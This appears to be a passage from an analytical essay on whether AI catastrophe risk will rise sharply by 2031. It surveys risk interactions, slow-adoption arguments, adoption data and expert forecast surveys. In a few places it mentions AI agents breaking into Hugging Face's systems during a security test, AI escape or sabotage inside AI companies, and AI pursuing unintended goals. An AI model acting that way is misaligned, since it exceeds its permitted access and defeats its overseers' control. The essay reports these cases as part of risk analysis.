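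Multiplication also makes it hard to say which cause is the main driver. Suppose AI doubles the number of attempts and political strain doubles the chance that each one succeeds. Either change alone would double the expected deaths, but together they quadruple them. AI alone would have produced a third of the increase and political strain alone another third, while the remaining third requires both. There is no correct way to divide that last third between the two causes, but removing either one would still halve the expected deaths.

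The Federation, like Hendrycks and Mazeika, warns against taking its formula literally, because the factors affect each other. For example, attackers who meet a stronger defence look for a weaker target. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that different disasters depend on different factors. People can cause severe harm by misusing AI systems that have almost no autonomy, but a formula that included autonomy as a factor might put the risk from those systems close to zero. The figure of 3.4 therefore illustrates how increases compound and is not an estimate.

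### How rivalry and distrust could raise the factors

**A race can shorten testing.** A company with a one-month lead over its rivals loses that lead if it spends two extra months looking for faults. If it releases the model early, the faults reach hospitals, banks and armies and make them more vulnerable. The Federation argues that commercial and geopolitical competition both weaken the incentive to slow down or to pay for protections that everyone shares. War adds to the pressure. The Federation says battlefield needs in the war between Russia and Ukraine sped up the experimental use of drones and autonomous weapons. The Bulletin's board points to the Trump administration's decision to revoke an executive order on AI safety. That decision reflects the administration's priorities, but we can't infer from it how much testing any company skipped.

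**Conflict gives more people a reason to attack.** The Federation treats threat as intent multiplied by capability. AI raises capability, and conflict raises intent. A government that can shut down another country's power grid has little reason to do it to a trading partner but may have a strong reason to do it to a wartime enemy. It can also act through contractors, volunteers or criminals and deny involvement, which makes retaliation harder and attacks more tempting.

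Conflict between states adds less to the risk of biological attacks by terrorists who already want to kill as many people as possible, because they need no further motive.

**Distrust slows the response.** If infections double every four days and people spend 12 days arguing over whether a warning is genuine, infections will have grown eightfold by the time they act. Distrust between governments can cause a similar delay if it makes them slow to share samples or data. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* describes a "vicious cycle" in which economic confrontation destroys trust between governments. As international rules weaken, governments feel they have less to lose from hostile acts, so they confront each other more.

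**One shock can raise several hazards at once.** A war between large states could push armies to adopt untested AI, give hackers new targets and stop health agencies from exchanging data. The water supply example left this out because it treated attempts as separate events and covered only one kind of attack.

### Why a shared cause makes the worst outcomes likelier

If a financial crash, a large outbreak of disease and a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid were independent events, each with a 10% chance of happening in any year, the chance of all three happening in the same year would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

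Now suppose that one year in five brings a severe confrontation between great powers. In those years each crisis has a 40% chance of happening, and in other years only 2.5%. Each still has a 10% chance on average, because 0.2 × 40% plus 0.8 × 2.5% is 10%. But the chance that all three happen in one year rises to almost 1.3%, about 13 times as high as before. Nearly all of that comes from the confrontation years, when the chance of all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%.

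The chance of at least one crisis in a year, by contrast, falls from 27% to 22%. A shared cause therefore makes quiet years more common and bad years much worse. Three crises in one year could also do more than three times the damage of one, since hospitals can't treat epidemic patients well without electricity. A forecaster who assumed the dangers were independent would miss most of the risk of a very bad year.

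The shared cause could be a technology instead of a war. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure, they may fail together. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) explore possible risks by imagining an electricity network in which AI trading agents all react the same way and make the market unstable.

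A shared cause makes the worst outcomes more likely, but it doesn't by itself make the risk grow from year to year. If confrontations kept happening in one year out of five, the chance of all three crises would stay at about 1.3% a year. If they happened in two years out of five, that chance would roughly double. The argument for a rise by 2031 therefore needs evidence that confrontations are becoming more frequent or more severe, or that more systems are starting to depend on the same few models. Evidence that the world is already tightly connected supports the claim that the risk is high, but not the claim that it is rising.

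### Catastrophe by accumulation

Some philosophers and AI researchers think society could collapse, or people could lose control of it, without any single great attack. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a very capable AI, with "accumulative" ones. In the second kind, AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society's ability to recover, until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

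Kasirzadeh's main example is a thought experiment, not a forecast, and is set in 2040, nine years after the end of 2031. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, manipulated media have divided the public, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of false stories make them unwilling to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

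The idea matters over shorter periods too, because steady damage can have sudden effects. A hospital that needs only one of its three backup generators can lose two without harming any patients. Someone who counted only injured patients would miss the growing danger, yet the next failure could kill people. Slow erosion could therefore produce a sharp rise in the annual hazard. This also makes the theory hard to test, because it predicts a period without disasters before the collapse. Kasirzadeh accepts that the theory needs more testing and proposes simulating how the disruptions affect one another.

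*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of slow loss, in which people could lose influence without an attack or a sudden jump in AI ability. People influence economies, cultures and governments partly through choices such as voting and shopping, and partly because these institutions need their work. If AI replaces that work, companies and states will have less reason to serve them. For example, a government funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens' goodwill than one that taxes their wages.

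The losses would then spread. Voters might try to protect human jobs by law, but companies that profit from replacing workers could use their new wealth to influence the law and public opinion. More replacement would bring them more wealth and influence. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people could permanently lose the ability to direct their own societies, and perhaps the ability to obtain what they need to survive.

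They give no date, but they do offer an indicator to watch, the share of US output that goes to workers' pay, which has been about 60% for over a century. A large and lasting fall in that share would suggest that the economic part of the process had begun, although it could have other causes. Even rapid erosion by 2031 might be only an early stage of what they fear, so their argument is more about the long-term direction than about a sharp rise in danger within five years.

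In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and leave out how real societies resist by organising, protesting and changing course. He adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of very powerful AI could cause major political conflict before such AI exists. Depending on who wins, the conflict might slow the spread of AI or make it more dangerous.

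This criticism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues explain why people might not notice and organise, arguing that companies' growing economic power would weaken the political and cultural means of resisting. Kasirzadeh's curve of rising danger includes temporary recoveries. But neither they nor Jedlička show whether the forces driving the decline would be stronger than the resistance.

### What would show that the dangers multiply

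We can't tell from a list of connected crises how strong the connections are. The World Economic Forum's links come from a survey that asked respondents which risks affect which others, so they are based on beliefs about causes. Even a real vicious cycle may do limited damage. Suppose each round of hostility between two governments provokes another round half as large. The total is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., which approaches twice the original hostility. If each round is 90% as large as the last, the total approaches ten times the original. If each round is larger than the last, hostility keeps growing until something else stops it. We would need measurements to tell these three kinds of vicious cycle apart.

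Some links also reduce danger. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union feared each other enough to set up hotlines and agree to limits on their arsenals. The Federation cites this as an example of governments managing a danger they could not remove. Rivalry can also slow technology down. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and the Federation reports that Chinese companies still face shortages of computing power. But the restrictions have also led China to build up its own chip industry, so their effect could be different by 2031. A trade war that caused a recession might also leave less money for training new models.

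The Bulletin, the Federation, the Forum, Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues mostly offer reasons to expect an interaction, not estimates of its size. An estimate would require comparing four situations. The numbers here are invented, and stand for serious cyberattacks a year per 100 hospitals:

| | Low political strain | High political strain |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers rarely use AI | 2 | 3 |
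| Attackers often use AI | 4 | ? |

If the two effects add, the missing number is 5, because AI adds two attacks to the original two and political strain adds one. If they multiply, it is 6, because AI doubles the original two and strain raises the result by half. A number well above 6 would mean that the effects reinforce each other more strongly than multiplication implies, and a number below 5 would mean that they partly cancel out.

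Filling in the table with real data would be difficult. Countries under strain may have poorer hospitals or report fewer attacks, so it would be better to follow the same hospitals before and after a sudden conflict than to compare countries. With four equal groups, researchers would also need about four times as many observations to measure an interaction as precisely as the effect of AI alone. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) cites a study of national shocks that occurred together between 1970 and 2019. Such records can show how often crises coincide but not, on their own, whether one made another worse.

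Nobody can fill in such a table for catastrophes that have never happened. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), we don't know how large the losses from different kinds of AI catastrophe would usually be, how much they would vary, or how bad the worst cases could get. Smaller events offer better evidence. Researchers could check whether companies cut testing time after a rival's release, whether AI-assisted attacks increase more in countries that enter a conflict, and whether places with low trust take longer to contain the same kind of incident. Forecasters could also estimate the probability of a catastrophe by 2031 for each combination of fast or slow AI progress and high or low international tension. Their answers would at least show whether people who say the dangers multiply give probabilities that fit that claim.

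## The view that the danger will grow slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think years or decades usually separate a new AI ability from its large effects on society. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world profoundly but gradually. People who forecast a steep rise in danger tend to assume that a more capable model soon makes the world more dangerous.

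Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the paper *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to keep improving. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, they wrote in their newsletter of the same name that neither this nor a breakthrough the next day would be a reason to change one's mind about their argument. They argue that benefits and harms mostly arise when people put AI to use, so slow adoption would spread out the effects even if abilities grew very fast. On this view, the time horizons and capability scores cited as evidence of a sharp rise in danger measure only AI's abilities, which are the first step in a long process.

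### Four stages, each with its own delay

Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divides that process into four stages:

1. **Invention.** Researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model. High computing costs can slow them down, and so can their habit of crowding around popular ideas.
2. **Products.** Companies turn the method into something people can rely on, such as a code editor. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could not let them learn by crashing.
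3. **Early adoption.** People work out when the product helps and when to distrust it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that use came to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.
4. **Adaptation.** Firms reorganise, and governments change laws. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity statistics. The large gains came when owners redesigned their factories around production lines and trained workers differently.

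A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but this removes only one of the delays in adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day, according to the newsletter.

A delay can postpone a sharp rise without making it gradual. If every firm took exactly ten years to adopt a new model, a jump in ability in 2027 would cause an equally sudden jump in effects in 2037. If a tenth of firms adopted the model each year instead, the effects would build up steadily, and about half would arrive by the end of 2031. Real firms are closer to the second case. They have also had since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to adapt to language models. By the end of 2031 they will have had nine years, though much less time to adapt to the models released that year.

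### Why the riskiest uses may be the slowest

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes do the most harm. With colleagues, they examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk of abuse. Most of the software used simple, decades-old statistical methods. Complicated models are harder to test for every situation that might arise, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration require evidence before hospitals can use them as medical devices.

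One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for sepsis. This shows why hospitals should be slow to adopt AI, but it is weaker evidence that they are, since they were already using the tool when the fault was discovered. Similarly, regulators introduced new limits on automated trading only after the "Flash Crash" of 2010, to which automated trading probably contributed.

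Competition can reward caution. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety partly explains why some of these companies did better than others. But they accept that competition didn't reward caution in social media. People can usually tell whether a self-driving car was at fault in a crash, whereas researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do. Companies may therefore have less reason to be careful with AI that does diffuse or hidden damage.

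Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that countries will race to adopt unsafe AI in ordinary industries, because a country that did so would suffer most of the resulting accidents itself. They compare this with nuclear power, where there was no race like the one to build nuclear weapons. However, they leave military AI out of their analysis, so they don't answer people who expect the danger to come mainly from conflict between states.

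### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% said yes between November 2025 and January 2026, and that firms' plans implied a rise to 22% within six months. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share between 17% and 20% from December to May. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* shows that by August, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI.

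Firms that had adopted AI often used it narrowly, with 57% using it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales. But adoption reached 50–60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

Figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable with later ones. The Bureau used to ask only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which might exclude a manager who drafts emails with a chatbot. The share was about 9% on that question in mid-2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Much of the apparent doubling to 18% could come from the new wording.

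Other surveys give much higher numbers because they count different things. In the Census figures, a café with five employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000. Weighting each firm by its workforce raises the 18% to 32%, which is the share of employees whose firm uses AI, though many of them may not use it themselves. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that when researchers asked individuals directly, about 41% said they used generative AI for work. Some of them probably use chatbots without their employer counting it as business use.

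Even slow adoption can add up over five years. If the Census share grew by five percentage points a year from 20% in mid-2026, nearly half of US firms would use AI by the end of 2031. The potential harm depends on what firms use it for. A firm that uses AI to write advertisements can manage without it for a week, but a power company that uses AI to balance its grid may not be able to.

### Why more code has not meant much more software

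The best evidence of a gap between ability and results comes from programming, where AI is most advanced. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

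They compared three generations of tools: programs that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three.

| What the researchers counted | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
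| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% (to 2.8 times the baseline), a figure people often quote, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not increased.

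Their explanation is that people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and zero would mean it can't replace it at all. A simplified version of their model shows what 0.25 implies. Let X be the amount of code, H the human work of reviewing and releasing it, and Y the finished software, with all three starting at 1. If code and human work have equal weight, then

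Y = (½X^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code without adding human work raises the amount of finished software by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. To double the finished software, the firm would also need at least 59% more human work, or a way for AI to do that work.

The limit therefore lasts only as long as people remain the bottleneck. Newer agents already do more than write code, and one that could review changes reliably would relax the limit. The study wasn't randomised, but developers who adopted AI had followed similar trends beforehand to the developers they were matched with, and the results for the oldest tools could be compared with field experiments.

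The study also leaves out software that companies use only internally. This omission matters for judging the danger because an AI company can benefit from improving its own training code without releasing an app or finding users.

Evidence from other industries is more subjective. In a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69% of firms used some form of AI, but 89% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, as @IT reports in *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three years. Few executives can measure such effects precisely, and these answered between November 2025 and January 2026, before the strongest current models were released. But they would probably have noticed if AI had already transformed most of these firms.

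AI's risks can be large even where its benefits are limited. In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 business owners who had been through its US small-business training programme, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). About 74% of the AI users had no formal policy on how employees could use it. These owners aren't typical of small-business owners, but their answers suggest that firms can adopt AI faster than they learn to control it.

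### Sceptical claims that 2026 has weakened

In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* described business adoption as "flatlining". It estimated that the share of Americans using AI at work, weighted by employment, had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. The Census figures for 2026 show neither a continuing decline nor explosive growth, which suggests that adoption is gradual rather than stalled.

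Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's impact on real software engineering seemed modest. That is now true of software releases but not of programmers' daily work. The same year, they said AI developers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves its successors. METR estimates that AI made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. This doesn't show that such a loop can sustain itself, but it makes "nowhere close" hard to defend.

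They have continued to test the idea. *At a glance*, their list of essays, describes two case studies they published in August 2026 as early evidence that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. They also admit that their whole theory is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about most of it. They doubt this because they think better software can't remove limits outside it, such as laws, slow experiments and people's unwillingness to hand over control.

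They also expect that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They give little weight to experiments in which AI persuades people to give a small bonus to charity, since people often donate anyway. This prediction is harder to check because researchers can't ethically test whether a chatbot could talk someone into a ruinous decision, and it may remain unrefuted mainly for that reason.

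### Users who don't have to wait

The main reply to the view that the danger will grow slowly is that some people can do harm with a new model the day they get it. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers doesn't need to retrain staff, satisfy a regulator or redesign a factory. The hospital can be attacked even if it hasn't adopted AI, because the criminal can target software it has used for years.

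In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about jobs but not their view of safety. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that they had never relied on slow adoption to limit misuse, since attackers can skip the delays. They rely instead on the balance between attack and defence. For example, automated tools have found software flaws faster than people for years, and they became an important part of defence because defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems.

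That balance can take time to recover. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down major shopping sites. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could upset the balance again and leave schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They say open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting access to a dangerous model would delay the danger only briefly.

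Slow adoption can even make attacks more dangerous, because defenders have to adopt new technology too. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software. If criminals start using it three months after its release, and a hospital installs equally good defences two years after the release, the hospital is exposed for 21 months. If AI companies release better models every few months, the hospital may still be preparing for one model when criminals start using the next.

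AI companies don't have to wait for customers to trust a system before running it, either. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a badly behaved AI system would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. For instance, a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly would be shut down and redesigned. This is a good reason to doubt that a hospital or bank would give such a system control, but it is less reassuring about what a system might do during testing. In July, OpenAI agents got into Hugging Face's systems during a security test, before any customer could have decided whether to trust them.

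Armies are somewhere in between. They have to buy equipment and train soldiers, which normally takes years, but during a war they may use a system before they have finished testing it.

The table shows how far slow adoption should limit different harms before 2032.

| Harm | What has to happen first | Protection from slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | Many firms reorganise their work | Strong |
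| Infrastructure that can't run without AI | Operators replace older systems and the staff who know them | Strong at first, weaker as dependence grows |
| Theft or sabotage with AI | An attacker gets access to a capable model | Weak, and slow defence may increase the harm |
| Biological attack with AI's help | An attacker also gets materials and laboratory skills | Weak, though the practical work causes other delays |
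| Harm from military AI | An army buys the system and decides to rely on it | Moderate in peacetime, weaker in war |
| Escape or sabotage by AI inside an AI company | The company trains the model and gives it access to computers | Almost none |

Even widespread dependence on AI could arrive faster than adoption surveys suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly distinguish having access to AI from using it, but an AI agent can cause damage even to people who don't use it. If a phone maker built an agent into its operating system with broad permissions, a fault could delete files belonging to people who had never used the agent. Narayanan and Kapoor say that an agent in control of almost every consumer device might cause a catastrophic loss of data, although they see so much power in one company as the bigger problem.

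Narayanan and Kapoor don't put a probability on any of this, and they object to treating all such probabilities alike. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk that AI causes a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended is similar, because it might be zero and research could tell us. They contrast it with a 10% chance of nuclear war over the next decade, which more observation would do little to settle because the outcome depends on events and decisions that haven't happened yet.

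## Why expert estimates of the five-year risk range from under 1% to over 20%

Narayanan and Kapoor don't put a probability on an AI catastrophe, but several hundred other specialists have. In late 2025, experts in a study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland gave an average probability of 21.5% that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. In mid-2026, the median expert on another panel put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. Much of the gap between these estimates comes from differences in what the researchers asked, whom they asked and how they combined the answers.

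### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

The 21.5% figure comes from the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, who surveyed 272 people from 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. Of those who named an employer, 102 worked at universities and nine at frontier AI companies. Some participants came from the British and Korean AI safety institutes and from large banks, according to the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

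Experts rated only the risks in their own fields, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was "over the next 5 years (2025-2030)". MIT FutureTech has published the question. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

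The experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no new protections against AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept this description short because a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, might have steered the answers. As a result, two experts may have had very different policies in mind.

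| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

These five risks had the highest average severity across all five levels of harm, but not necessarily the highest chance of catastrophe. The experts gave AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, well above their estimate for false information. The intervals show only how much the averages might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, so a narrow interval doesn't mean the experts are likely to be right.

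Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

The experts therefore believed that fairly ordinary measures could cut some of the largest risks nearly in half. They may have thought those risks were easier to reduce, or their higher estimates may only have left more room for a reduction. The study's results fit either explanation, and it included no question about which measures would work.

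### Harm that accumulates without a disaster

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a "one-in-five chance" of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions. The scale behind that figure covered ten kinds of harm, and deaths were only one of them. Losses of more than $100 billion, power failures across several countries or a worldwide loss of privacy also counted as catastrophic. Most people who hear of a one-in-five chance of catastrophe probably imagine a single terrible event, and Axios' description encouraged this.

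The experts were also estimating a risk's total harm over five years, not the harm from one event. $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year, and some written comments used that yearly figure. One expert wrote that AI financial scams "already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year". Another comment, perhaps from the same person, made a similar claim about cyberattacks that use AI.

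This reading matters because actual losses are large. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, although criminals didn't use AI for all of it. At that rate, losses would total about $105 billion over five years. An expert who added up losses this way could be almost certain of a "catastrophe" while expecting the next five years to be no worse than 2025. That is a fair answer to the question, but it doesn't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Saeri and colleagues published only a selection of the comments, so we don't know how many experts reasoned like this.

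The scale for financial losses also has a gap. "Severe" losses run from $100 million to $10 billion, and "catastrophic" losses start at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level. The researchers had planned to start the catastrophic level at $10 billion. They raised the threshold after a trial with six experts, partly because some kinds of harm already cost more than $10 billion a year, and they didn't add a sixth level because they decided it would make the survey too demanding. Experts who expected a $50 billion loss had to round it up or down, and those who rounded up raised the estimated chance of catastrophe.

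It is also hard to tell how much of the risk to attribute to AI. A reader commenting on the forum post *Prioritizing risks from AI*, which announced the results, wondered whether the probabilities would change much if the experts considered all causes of harm and not only AI. If they wouldn't, AI might be present in everything that causes the harm without having increased the risks. A bank fraud in 2030 will probably involve AI, just as one today involves a telephone or a computer, but the same criminals might have stolen the same money without it.

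### Why eighteen 10% risks don't make catastrophe nearly certain

It is tempting to combine the 18 risks into one figure. If each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and all were independent, the chance of avoiding every one would be 0.9 multiplied by itself 18 times, or 15%. The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would then be

1 − 0.9^18 = 85%

That is about a 32% chance every year. Saeri and colleagues warn against this step because they didn't ask about the risks jointly, and catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

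The categories also overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to cause harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from AI's abilities, whether through misuse, accident or unintended goals. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, the attack would belong in both. Competition between developers is a separate risk in the study, but it would do most of its damage by causing other listed risks, for example by leading a company to release a faulty model too early.

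If every catastrophe in the study came from the same few events, the chance of at least one could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the most likely single risk. The experts' answers are compatible with any probability from 21.5% to more than 85%. The answers also don't show whether the danger is growing, because each gives only one probability for one period.

### What the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects

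The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more information about timing. It covers the ninth round of questions to the same panel whose median date for AGI is 2050. AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered the questions between 19 May and 10 June.

One question was about whether AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years. The forecasters considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

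| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the institute's estimates, rapid progress makes such a catastrophe more than 12 times as likely by 2030. The institute's headline figure of about five times applies to 2050 and 2100. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that the risk rises mainly because fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

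The forecasters also estimated the probability of a catastrophe of this size from any cause, which partly answers the question about attribution. The median expert gave a 15% chance of one by 2100 if progress is rapid. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each person, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Those who gave AI a large share thought it was becoming so involved in other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Their answers may therefore include some wars and epidemics that AI would make only slightly worse.

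Another question concerned a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

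### What the panel's dates imply about a rise

Experts and superforecasters on the panel both estimated that this smaller event, if it occurs at all, has a 25% chance of coming by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives a rough chance of 15.5% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

The chance of no event is 84.5% by 2031, 69% by 2035 and 38% by the end of 2050, and the annual hazards are calculated from these figures. For example, if no event has happened by 2031, the chance of none by 2035 is 69/84.5, or about 82%, which is equivalent to an annual hazard of 4.9% over those four years.

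The published summary doesn't specify whether "by 2031" means the start or the end of that year, so the table shows both, counting from mid-2026.

| Period | Annual hazard if "by" means the end of the year | Annual hazard if "by" means the start of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2031 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 2035 to the end of 2050 | 3.9% | 3.7% |

On either reading, the hazard rises by a third to two thirds and then falls slightly. The superforecasters' figures follow a similar pattern, at 3.4%, 5.8% and 5.0%, if "by" a given year means by the end of that year. A sharp rise would be several times larger than these increases.

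These are averages over several years, however, and the annual hazard could rise more steeply than they suggest. Suppose it is 1% in 2027, grows by one percentage point a year to 5% in 2031 and then stays there. The chance of an event would be 14% by the end of 2031 and 30% by the end of 2035, almost the same as the panel's figures, even though the hazard rose fivefold in four years. The panel's estimates don't show a sharp rise, but their dates are too far apart to rule one out.

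Multiplying medians is also only approximate, because the median for each question may come from a different person. In a hypothetical panel of three, one expert gives a 90% chance of the event by 2050 and thinks 10% of that chance falls before 2031, which makes 9%. The second gives 62% and 50%, which makes 31%, and the third gives 20% and 25%, which makes 5%. The medians of their answers are 62% and 25%, as on the real panel, and multiply to 15.5%, but the median of the three results is 9%. The true figure for the real panel could be higher or lower than 15.5%, and calculating it would require each expert's answers.

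The forecasts for the much larger catastrophe suggest a different pattern. Its forecast chance between mid-2026 and the end of 2030 is 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, or an average of about 0.02% and 0.22% a year. Today's risk is the same in both cases, so it can't be above about 0.02% a year unless the danger falls when progress is slow. Rapid progress would then have to raise it at least twelvefold for the average to reach 0.22%. By that reasoning, the median expert does expect a sharp rise if progress is rapid, although from a tiny starting point. With slow progress, the rise would be smaller and later, to about 0.05% a year between 2031 and 2050.

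This inference is weaker than the arithmetic makes it look. Someone who learned that progress would be rapid might also conclude that today's AI was more dangerous than it seemed, which would raise the starting point. And probably few forecasters can tell a risk of 0.08% from one of 0.2%, since nobody gets enough practice with such rare events to learn the difference.

### The disputed 23% chance of rapid progress

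How much this matters depends on how likely rapid progress is. The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025), originally misdescribed what the experts had estimated about this. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out the error, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal then explained it in detail on the Effective Altruism Forum.

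The survey had asked what percentage of the panel's own members would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress when 2030 came. titotal distinguishes three questions that are easy to confuse:

- How likely is progress to be rapid?
- How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The survey contained the third question, a footnote described the second, and the main text presented the answers as if they were to the first.

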